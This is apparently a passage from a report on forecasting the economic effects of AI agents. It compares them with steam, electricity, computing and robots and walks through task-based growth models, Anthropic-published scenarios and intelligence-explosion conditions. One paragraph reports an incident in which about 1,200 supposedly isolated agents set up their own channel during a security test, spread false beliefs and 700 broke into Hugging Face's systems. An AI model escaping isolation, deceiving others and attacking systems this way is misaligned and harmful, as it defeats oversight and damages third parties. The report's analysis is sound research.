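The higher figure for electricity in the 1920s includes an estimate of what factories gained by reorganising. Once each machine had its own electric motor, manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines more freely.

Steam gave its main boost to productivity about 80 years after James Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, steam supplied only as much power in Britain as water did. Watt's engines burned a lot of coal, and high-pressure engines, which burned less than half as much, became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s.

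Computing contributed to growth much sooner after its invention than steam or electricity did. The microchip appeared in 1959, and by the 1980s computing was adding more to growth each year than either of them ever had. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computing.

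These figures don't show how much slower growth would have been without each technology. Crafts calls that a much harder question, because the money that went into computers might have bought other useful machines. The electricity figures are also tentative.

Historians disagree about which industries gained from computing. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) describes a first phase in which the makers of computers and software contributed strongly to US productivity growth, and a second in which the heaviest users did. Other research found that the gains stayed mostly with the makers. On either account, chip makers and AI developers could see gains from agents well before the accounts departments that use them do.

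### Robots, office scripts and driverless cars

Industrial robots are the best-measured example of routine automation. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) studied 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when the number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48. Productivity grew more in industries that added robots faster. Those industries might have been improving anyway, so Graetz and Michaels also estimated the effect using the share of each industry's 1980 working hours in jobs that robots could later do. This share predicted which industries would add robots, and these estimates also showed that robots raised productivity.

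By a conservative estimate, robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about as much as steam did at its height, although the industries that used robots made up less than a third of the economy. The gains got smaller as industries added more robots. Computing equipment and software added two to three times as much to growth as robots did, but the services they provided were worth at least five times as much, so robots seem to have been good value.

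This research has no separate figure for office scripts, such as those that match invoices with orders. Statisticians count them as software, so their effect is already part of the computing figures. A forecaster who uses computing as the reference class shouldn't add a separate amount for scripts.

Driverless cars are more like agents, because they choose a route, watch the road and change their plans. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for them. No car finished, and the best covered just over 7 miles of the roughly 150-mile course. Five cars finished the next year's race. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, but Waymo, which grew out of it, didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In spring 2025, Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, while Americans make billions of car journeys a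 week. The effect on national productivity was therefore still close to zero 20 years after the first successful race.

Driverless cars took so long partly because they have to handle rare and dangerous situations, and a mistake can kill someone. Agents that prescribe drugs or run a chemical plant face similar obstacles and could take as long. An agent that drafts reports or checks invoices makes less serious mistakes, and people can reverse most of them, so driverless cars are too pessimistic a comparison for much office work.

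### Labour savers and research tools

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish technologies by how long they keep raising growth. A one-off labour saver, such as the light bulb, stops raising productivity once it has spread. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric dynamo, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, makes research more efficient, so later discoveries come sooner.

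Suppose that a labour-saving technology raises productivity by 5% over ten years and then stops adding to it, while a research tool adds 0.2 percentage points to growth every year. The research tool has added only 2% after ten years, but it catches up after about 25 years and has added about twice as much after 50. So whether AI is good at research could matter far more in the long run than in a ten-year forecast. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, makes a similar point about the First Industrial Revolution, whose essence was a new method of invention rather than rapid short-run productivity growth.

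Baily and colleagues think generative AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a research tool. As evidence of its spread, they cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 50% of US workers had used AI at work, though only 13% used it daily. Estimates of the share of firms using AI differ widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17% in March 2026, while McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025, from a sample with many large corporations.

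Further inventions include chat interfaces, coding assistants and agents themselves. AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Baily and colleagues calculate that the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by 24% a year from 2007 to 2024. Computer prices fell by around 20% a year during the earlier computing boom, while the cost of steam power fell by about 2% a year between 1830 and 1870. The rapid fall in price is a good reason to expect AI to spread more like computers than like steam.

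The evidence on research is weaker. Since 2019, AI-related patents have been about 50% above their earlier level, about 60 listed companies a quarter mention AI in connection with research, and scientists use Anthropic's chatbot a lot relative to how many of them there are. These figures suggest that researchers use AI, but not that they discover more because of it. The self-driving laboratories described earlier are more direct evidence, because researchers counted how many experiments the planners made unnecessary.

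Baily and colleagues also warn that the recent trend in productivity already includes gains from computers and older kinds of machine learning. If those gains are worth 0.6 percentage points a year and are fading, generative AI would have to add 0.6 points just to keep growth where it is. A forecaster therefore can't simply add the gain from a reference class to recent growth.

### How often technologies jump

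All of these classes involve gradual gains. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which a technology suddenly improved far more than its past trend predicted. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, it should reach 610 after five years. If it reached 800 instead, it was 95 years ahead of the trend.

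*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends (38 in the final count) and identifies ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. These include the first large Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The most extreme modern case is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

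AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one such jump in 32% of the trends it examined. It calls this only a loose upper bound on the chance that a typical technology will jump, because the researchers picked trends that they or others already suspected of jumping. A proper base rate would need a sample of technologies chosen for other reasons.

The figure also doesn't predict when a jump will come. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump each year, or about 1% over ten years. But that average includes long periods with little data, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate could be higher. AI Impacts has changed its emphasis. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate "extremely low", while Grace concluded two years later that large jumps were more common than she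 had thought, though still not that common. Both descriptions are reasonable, because large jumps are rare in any given year but accounted for 14% of the total progress in these trends.

A jump in what a machine can do is also more likely than a jump in its practical value. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. One of the ten big jumps was the SS Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons also weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

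Practical value can jump when steady progress crosses a threshold. Aircraft improved gradually, but they were no use for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When one managed it in 1919, the record speed for the crossing roughly quadrupled. The value of AI agents could jump in the same way if a small improvement in reliability means that people no longer have to check the agents' work. But different jobs would cross this threshold in different years, so national productivity would still rise fairly smoothly.

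### A ten-year forecast from each class

Suppose that agents add as much to productivity growth as an earlier technology did. If that is g percentage points a year, the total gain after ten years is

(1 + g/100)^10 − 1

| Reference class | Points a year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Electricity, 1919–1929, including reorganised factories | 0.37 | 3.8% |
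| Industrial robots, 1993–2007 | 0.36 | 3.7% |
| Computing, 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 8.0% |
| Computing, 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 16.1% |

The highest forecast is 16 times the lowest, and averaging the rows doesn't solve this because the average depends on which rows are included. The average of all five is 6.5%, but leaving out the computing boom of 1995–2004 lowers it to 4.1%, and the data don't determine which rows to include.

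The choice of period matters as much as the choice of technology. Electricity added nearly four times as much in the 1920s as in the two decades before, so the forecaster has to decide how far along agents are. The next ten years may resemble electricity's early period if agents are a new technology, but if they are the latest use of computers, much of the slow work of building networks and digitising records is already done.

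The third step, adjusting for the case at hand, brings the classes closer together. Robots added 0.36 points a year from less than a third of the economy. If agents brought similar gains to two-thirds of it, they would add about 0.72 points a year, or 7.4% over ten years. That is close to the figure for early computing. The estimate may be too high, since the gains from robots shrank as their numbers grew.

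Computing seems the best starting point, because agents run on existing computers, are getting cheaper at a similar rate, and mostly do office work. The comparison with computing suggests a ten-year gain of roughly 8% to 16%. Tamkin and McCrory's first estimate of 1.8 points a year would add up to 20% over the same period, more than computing added in its best decade. This is another reason to think the estimate was too high for the AI of 2025, though agents have improved since.

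### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for relying on comparisons with earlier technologies. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. A better model directly speeds up the first. The other two depend on trying products in real conditions, where failures can have serious consequences, and on changes to jobs, rules and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

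So far the evidence mostly supports the view that practical gains lag behind capabilities. Forecasters greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do, yet national productivity growth is still ordinary. Driverless cars followed the same path, with an impressive demonstration and then many years of work on rare cases.

Critics reply that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. Half of US workers had tried it at work within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count anyone who has tried a free or cheap product, however little they use it. The 13% who use AI daily are a better guide to productivity, and few of their employers will have reorganised around agents. Judging by computing, Kishtainy (2025) argues in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, AI should affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, even if it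 doesn't produce the spectacular growth some enthusiasts expect.

A more serious objection is that earlier machines didn't direct their own work. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, so people took decades to work out how to use it well. Agents can do some of that redesign work themselves. GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software is an example, since replacing old software is one of the slowest parts of changing how a company works.

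People still have to agree to the changes. An agent could connect an accounts department's old systems and write new rules for its invoices, but managers and auditors would have to decide who is responsible if the agent pays the wrong supplier. Suppose that reorganising an industry takes ten years, six for technical work and four for agreement, training and regulation. If agents make the technical work ten times faster, the whole process still takes 4.6 years, though that is much less time than industry took to reorganise around electricity.

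Bayesian Investor argues that new companies could avoid some of this delay by starting with agents. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually, but thinks AI could also be a "revolutionary technology". If agents come to do most human work, including running companies, steam, electricity and computing are the wrong reference class, because all three needed people to run them. For the next few years, while people still decide what most agents do and check the results, the normal-technology view is the better default.

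## Economic models that turn task savings into growth

Economists can estimate the size of the gain from AI by looking at past gains from steam or computing. They can also estimate how much AI saves on individual tasks and add up the savings.

### From task savings to national productivity

Suppose that checking invoices makes up 1% of all costs in the economy, and that AI makes this work 30% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.3% less labour and capital. If people use what they saved to produce other things, total output rises by about 0.3%.

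In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that a small cost saving on one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving times the activity's share of spending. This result, known as Hulten's theorem, holds regardless of who supplies whom or how easily customers can switch between products. It requires competitive markets, where prices reflect what the same labour and capital could have produced elsewhere, and constant returns, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles the output. The saving must be small because a large one changes how people divide their spending.

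Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = E × P × C × L

E is the share of the economy in tasks that AI could help with ("exposed" tasks), and P is the share of those that are worth automating. Together they give the share of the economy where firms use AI. C is the saving in labour costs on those tasks. L is labour's share of the total cost, which matters because AI doesn't make the office or the electricity cheaper. With Acemoglu's inputs,

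0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

If firms use AI on 4.6% of the economy and cut costs there by about 14%, total factor productivity rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
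|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Exposure explains the largest part of the gap. Changing exposure alone raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Also changing the share worth automating raises it to 4.3%, and the other two inputs account for the rest. OECD economists' estimate falls in between. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) summarises the OECD calculation as roughly 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8% over ten years.

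Exposure is especially hard to estimate for agents. In the most widely used ratings, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A broader version also counts tasks where the model would need extra software that developers haven't built yet. Agents are language models connected to extra software of this kind, so estimates of their exposure depend on guesses about future products.

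The 23% share worth automating has a similar problem. The critique *contra acemoglu on ai* traces it to a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, which covered computer vision, not language models. The share should also rise as AI gets cheaper. Acemoglu's 0.66% is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2024 assistants at 2024 prices, but probably too low for agents.

### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the same multiplication into a larger model that also covers investment, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The paper describes three scenarios without giving them probabilities. Its results are for the start of 2030, and most are relative to an economy without AI.

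| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Extra TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Extra GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
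| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the substantial scenario, the formula gives

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.032

where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the productivity gain, and 0.60 is labour's share of income. The gains per task are cautious compared with Tamkin and McCrory's estimate from Claude conversations. The starting values, for mid-2026, are about a quarter of that estimate on a logarithmic scale.

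GDP rises by much more than TFP because the economy also adds capital. When AI takes over a task, the firm spends money on computers and data centres instead of wages. The return on capital rises, which attracts more investment. Approximately,

extra GDP = extra TFP + capital's share of income × extra capital

Capital earns 40% of income, so the modest scenario gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.6%. The substantial scenario gives 3.1 + 0.4 × 13.8 = 8.6%, slightly more than the model's 8.3%, mainly because the shortcut leaves out job losses.

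Extra GDP overstates how much better off people are, because some of it comes from added capital. Someone has to save or borrow to pay for the data centres, and the equipment wears out. Korinek and colleagues' TFP figures are therefore the better ones to compare with Acemoglu's. In their modest scenario, the TFP gain by 2030 matches what Acemoglu expected in ten years.

How easily the economy can add capital strongly affects the projected GDP gain and can determine whether wages rise or fall. The main results assume that investors supply 3% more capital for every 1% rise in its rental price. Under that assumption, extra GDP in the extreme scenario is 32%, and the average wage is 10% higher than without AI. If investors supply only 1% more, extra GDP is 21% and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI. If they supply any amount at the old price, extra GDP is 43% and the average wage is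 30% higher.

Research adds little to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the larger research budgets of a richer economy raise the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes this scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems", meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Korinek and colleagues assume large gains per task and don't calculate the effect of self-improvement, so growth of 15% is not evidence that self-improvement would produce those gains.

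### What changes when a system can plan

The formula counts savings on tasks that people already pay for. That suits assistants, which mostly help with existing work, but it misses some of what agents might do.

An agent can take over a whole process. In an accounts department, a mismatched invoice might pass between four people, who each spend ten minutes on it after it has waited a day in their queue. A trial of an assistant would measure how much of each ten minutes the assistant saves. An agent that handles the invoice from start to finish also removes the handovers and might find that one of the steps was unnecessary. The formula still works if someone measures the cost of the whole process before and after the agent takes over, but economists have so far mostly used inputs from single tasks.

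New products are a more basic problem, because something that nobody buys yet has no share of spending. Suppose a small shop would pay up to $300 a month to have someone check every delivery against its order overnight. A person would charge $2,000, so the shop goes without. If an agent does it for $50, the shop gains $250 a month, but the formula counts none of that gain. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. That seems right for the long run but is less clear over ten years, since new products also take time to spread.

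The formula also leaves out the lasting gains from better research tools. To include them, Bontadini and colleagues split the economy into a part that creates knowledge, such as software and designs, and a part that uses it. AI makes knowledge cheaper to produce, and other firms then use more of it. They estimate that this could raise annual labour productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe, where firms have been slower to invest in software and gain less from it.

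Bontadini and colleagues think AI's effect on productivity already shows in US data. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and software accounted for half of the increase. But most of that software was ordinary programs, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Software's contribution makes a large effect from AI plausible, but the data can't show how much of the rise came from AI.

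### Competence and coordination

Agents could also change the size of firms and who works in them. In the standard task model, constant returns mean that ten small firms produce as much as one large firm with the same workers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) drops this assumption and distinguishes competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts).

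In one model's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so the weaker one holds it back, and anyone working alone has an overall competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 3 at both tasks would beat each of these people individually but not a mixed team. Benchmarks that compare AI with one person at a time can therefore make it look closer to replacing a company's staff than it is.

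Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In the example,

output per worker = competence × gain from dividing the work × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information in handovers. Output per worker then peaks at a size of

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

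The best firm size is 6 workers when c is 0.75 and 174 when c is 0.99. If c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for best size, so better skills make a firm more productive without making it larger.

The model therefore has two thresholds. If AI becomes more competent than every person at every task, output gets cheaper but AI firms stay small. If AI's coordination rises above 1, one giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output, even if the AI's skills are modest. Smaller markets can still support firms staffed by people.

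Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly. In one version of the example, AI gets steadily better at tasks, and a mixed firm cuts its human specialists a few at a time until none are left. In another, AI gets better at coordination instead. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point, all-AI firms become cheaper than firms of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. A forecaster who extended the employment trend would have had no warning. The numbers are invented, and Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'", but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact values.

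Today's agents seem well short of the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39–70% worse. They also cite an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board during a security test. The agents spread false beliefs about how the test worked, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, but a joint attack by 700 agents also suggests that agents can sometimes coordinate rather well.

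Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination helps explain why such capable AI has changed the economy so little. Slow adoption would also explain this. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by studying firms that have already reorganised around agents. If coordination is the main obstacle, even those firms should struggle to use large teams of agents.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

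Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) adds numerical estimates to the old argument between Karnofsky and Gwern about tools and agents. It compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow.

Output in the two worlds is

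Tool World: K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: K^0.35 × (A × (H + wN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of w people, where w is between 1 and 10.

The number of agents depends on the amount of computing hardware. Annual spending on hardware is between 0.3% and 10% of GDP, and hardware prices fall by 15% a year until they reach 1% of their 2025 level. Each unit of hardware runs between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so their number can grow faster than the amount of hardware.

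Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people.

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, with a different random combination of values each time.

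| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's annual growth was higher by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. In some simulations the difference was more than 10 points. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly because its agents were inefficient and had little hardware.

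The report variously gives the average size of Agent World's economy in 2045 as "nearly four times", "three times" and 3.6 times that of Tool World's. The detailed results support 3.6, but a few enormous economies pull up that average, so it is a poor guide to a typical simulation. Twenty years of growth at 4.6% instead of 2.0% makes an economy only about 1.65 times as large. In a thousand simulations, a single economy a thousand times larger than its Tool World counterpart would add 1 to the average.

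Sytsma also tested which inputs matter most. Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth difference from the inputs, then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of hardware mattered most, and the share of GDP spent on hardware and the agents' research ability were also important. This ranking partly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose, since agents per unit of hardware varied by a factor of 1,000 and the agents' productivity in ordinary work by a factor of only 10.

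Most of the gap between Agent World and Tool World follows from how Sytsma defined them. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising", because human population growth limits Tool World's growth by definition. Tools in the model speed up research by a fixed percentage and don't directly help anyone else work faster. If they instead made every worker twice as productive over the 20 years, and capital kept pace, Tool World would grow about 3.5 percentage points a year faster, closing nearly all of the mean gap.

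Other assumptions favour Agent World. Its agents can replace people in every job, so human labour never limits output. The model also leaves out unemployment, power shortages and AI accidents. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of what might happen if labour stopped being scarce, and are of little use for predicting what a company would gain by replacing its chatbot with an agent.

Sytsma uses the results to estimate the cost of caution. To make up for the output lost by 2045, Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. This estimate depends on all the assumptions above, and it would be much lower if better tools closed most of the growth gap.

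### Testing the assumptions

These models predict growth poorly because their results depend heavily on guessed inputs, but they are much more useful for finding which guesses matter. In Acemoglu's model, for example, raising labour's share of costs from 53.5% to 60% increases the TFP gain only from 0.66% to 0.75%, so critics have more reason to dispute his estimate of exposure to AI. In Korinek and colleagues' model, whether AI replaces workers or helps them has almost no direct effect on TFP but a large effect on how much income goes to wages.

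The models also make it easier to see where people disagree. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who had answered every question it needed. The median result was 8.6% extra GDP by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. Controlled experiments can help to settle that disagreement more easily than one about GDP in 2030.

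We may be able to tell fairly soon which of the three scenarios is closest by tracking one of the model's inputs, the share of all work done with AI. All three scenarios start from the same estimate of 1.4% for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of the work on them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts the share in 2030 at 4%, 12% or nearly a third, depending on the scenario. The table shows how fast the share would have to grow in each, assuming a constant rate.

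| Scenario | Share of work done with AI, start of 2030 | Doubling time | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 28 months | 2.2% |
| Substantial | 12% | 14 months | 3.5% |
| Extreme | 30% | 9.5 months | 5.2% |

Economists would first have to agree on how to measure AI use at work. By the measure Todd used to score forecasts, AI was assisting 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the extreme scenario implies for the end of 2027. Korinek and colleagues chose a conservative measure that ignores rarely used tasks and gives half weight to AI use that assists a worker. The two measures differ by more than the scenarios do in 2027, so a forecaster has to use one measure consistently and track how fast it grows.

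## Conditions under which historical patterns would break

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US GDP grows by 15% in a single year. That would break the historical pattern only if growth in output or technology stayed outside the range of past trends. A one-off rise in level also speeds up growth, but only until the gain has spread.

A one-off productivity gain and a lasting rise in productivity growth can look identical for years. Suppose productivity normally grows 2% a year, and agents make every worker 20% more productive over five years and then add nothing more. Growth would be about 5.8% a year for five years and then return to 2%. A lasting rise to 5.8% would produce the same figures for those first five years. After 20 years, output per hour would be 1.8 times its starting level with the one-off gain and 3.1 times with the lasting rise. Because a lasting break from the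 historical pattern shows up late in growth figures, a forecaster has to ask beforehand whether the conditions for one hold.

### When technology speeds up its own improvement

Economists often describe the growth of technology with a formula for new ideas:

dA/dt = A^φ × S^λ

A is the level of technology and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if the easy discoveries are running out.

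Now suppose that AI does the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology. Replacing S with A gives

growth rate = (dA/dt) / A = constant × A^(φ + λ − 1)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if φ + λ is more than 1 and lowers it if the sum is less than 1. In the second case, progress fades even though AI keeps adding to research. The table gives an example of each case, with λ at 0.75 and growth starting at 2% a year.

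| | φ = −1.4 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| φ + λ | −0.65 | 1.25 |
| Years for technology to double | 65 | 32 |
| Years for the next doubling | 203 | 27 |
| Years for the one after that | 638 | 23 |
| Growth rate after three doublings | 0.06% | 3.4% |

At a steady 2% growth rate, each doubling would take 35 years, so even the accelerating example looks ordinary for a long time. In theory, that example reaches infinite technology after 200 years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, and note that in finite systems, frictions normally slow it long before that point, producing an S-curve.

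For the economy as a whole, the evidence favours the left-hand column. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the source of that column's exponents, cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. With these exponents, that 36-fold increase is only enough to keep technology growing at about 1.3% a year. The same pattern, usually described as ideas getting harder to find, appears within industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

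AI software may be different. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a single number for the same condition, the "returns to research effort":

r = λ / (1 − φ)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, or equivalently when φ + λ is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents give an r of 0.31. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high, AI did all the research, and no other bottlenecks arose, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

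The estimates of r rest on little data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

### Explosive growth without the feedback

Growth can also explode when φ + λ is below 1, if something else keeps increasing research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of effective AI researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, because companies build more computers and use them more efficiently. Even with φ at −1.4, technology then improves about 50-fold in ten years, an improvement that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

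That is growth of nearly 50% a year, far outside anything in the historical record, but it depends on the fivefold increases continuing. Once research effort stopped growing, technological progress would slow again, because ideas would still be getting harder to find. The calculation also assumes that an extra AI researcher adds to progress whether or not a laboratory is free to test its ideas.

### Data for predictions and data for inventions

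*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) explains why agents that gather their own data normally don't keep growth accelerating, even though each job an agent does can make it better at the next one.

In their model, a firm chooses a way of working without knowing exactly which one is best. The best choice keeps changing, partly in ways that data can predict and partly at random. In the simplest version,

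expected quality = quality of a perfect choice − squared prediction error − effect of pure chance

More data reduces only the prediction error, which can't fall below zero.

A hypothetical bakery would earn $100 a day if it always baked the right amount. Wrong guesses cost it $10 a day, $4 of which comes from events nobody could have foreseen. If the other $6 shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, ten times as much data saves the bakery $5.40 a day. Another tenfold increase saves 54 cents more, and no amount of data can raise its earnings above $96 a day.

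Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that better predictions alone could sustain growth only if perfect foresight made infinite output possible and nothing that matters to production were random. Both conditions are unlikely. They find the first implausible because an economy that knew tomorrow's conditions could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow. Old data also loses value as conditions change, so the bakery has to keep collecting data just to keep its predictions from getting worse. Active learning would bring the bakery close to the $96 limit with fewer observations, but wouldn't raise that limit.

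Early growth can still be very fast. A firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and learns slowly. As it gets more data, its products improve and it sells more, which brings in more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that growth can accelerate during this stage, and that it can make sense for a young firm to lose money in order to learn. A company that runs on agents might therefore grow explosively for several years without any change in the long-run pattern.

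The exception is data that leads to inventions. A forecast of tomorrow's demand is worthless the day after, but if the bakery's records reveal a better way to make dough, it can go on using that method and improve it further. In this version of the model, quality builds on itself:

quality today = quality yesterday + improvement

Data makes each improvement better targeted, and growth can continue indefinitely, but it doesn't accelerate, because even perfect data can only make each improvement as large as the best one available. For growth to speed up, inventions must also make later inventions easier or fund enough extra research, so the condition on φ + λ applies again. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the data that agents gather will be used. Agents that predict stock levels, prices and late payments bring a one-off gain, however many firms use them.

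### Steps that hold up the rest

Even if the feedback is strong enough, a step that nobody can speed up may stop it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth across the whole economy while other essential tasks lag behind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates their argument.

Suppose AI speeds up half of the work in a research project by 30% every year, while people do the other half at the same speed as before. The whole project gets 13% faster in the first year but only 2% faster in the tenth, and by Amdahl's law it can never become more than twice as fast, however fast the AI gets. Giving AI more of the work would raise that limit. If the share left to people fell from a half to a quarter, the project could become up to four times as fast. Growth could keep accelerating only if that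 share kept shrinking towards zero.

*Efficiency vs Capability* applies this to AI research, separating improvements that make AI cheaper to run from those that let it do new tasks. A lasting acceleration needs both. If AI only gets cheaper, companies will have huge numbers of AI researchers waiting for people to do the remaining work. With gains in capability alone, the supply of AI researchers stops growing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

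Fields of science differ widely in how much of their work is physical. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Jones and others estimated gains by field from 207,000 research sessions in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026).

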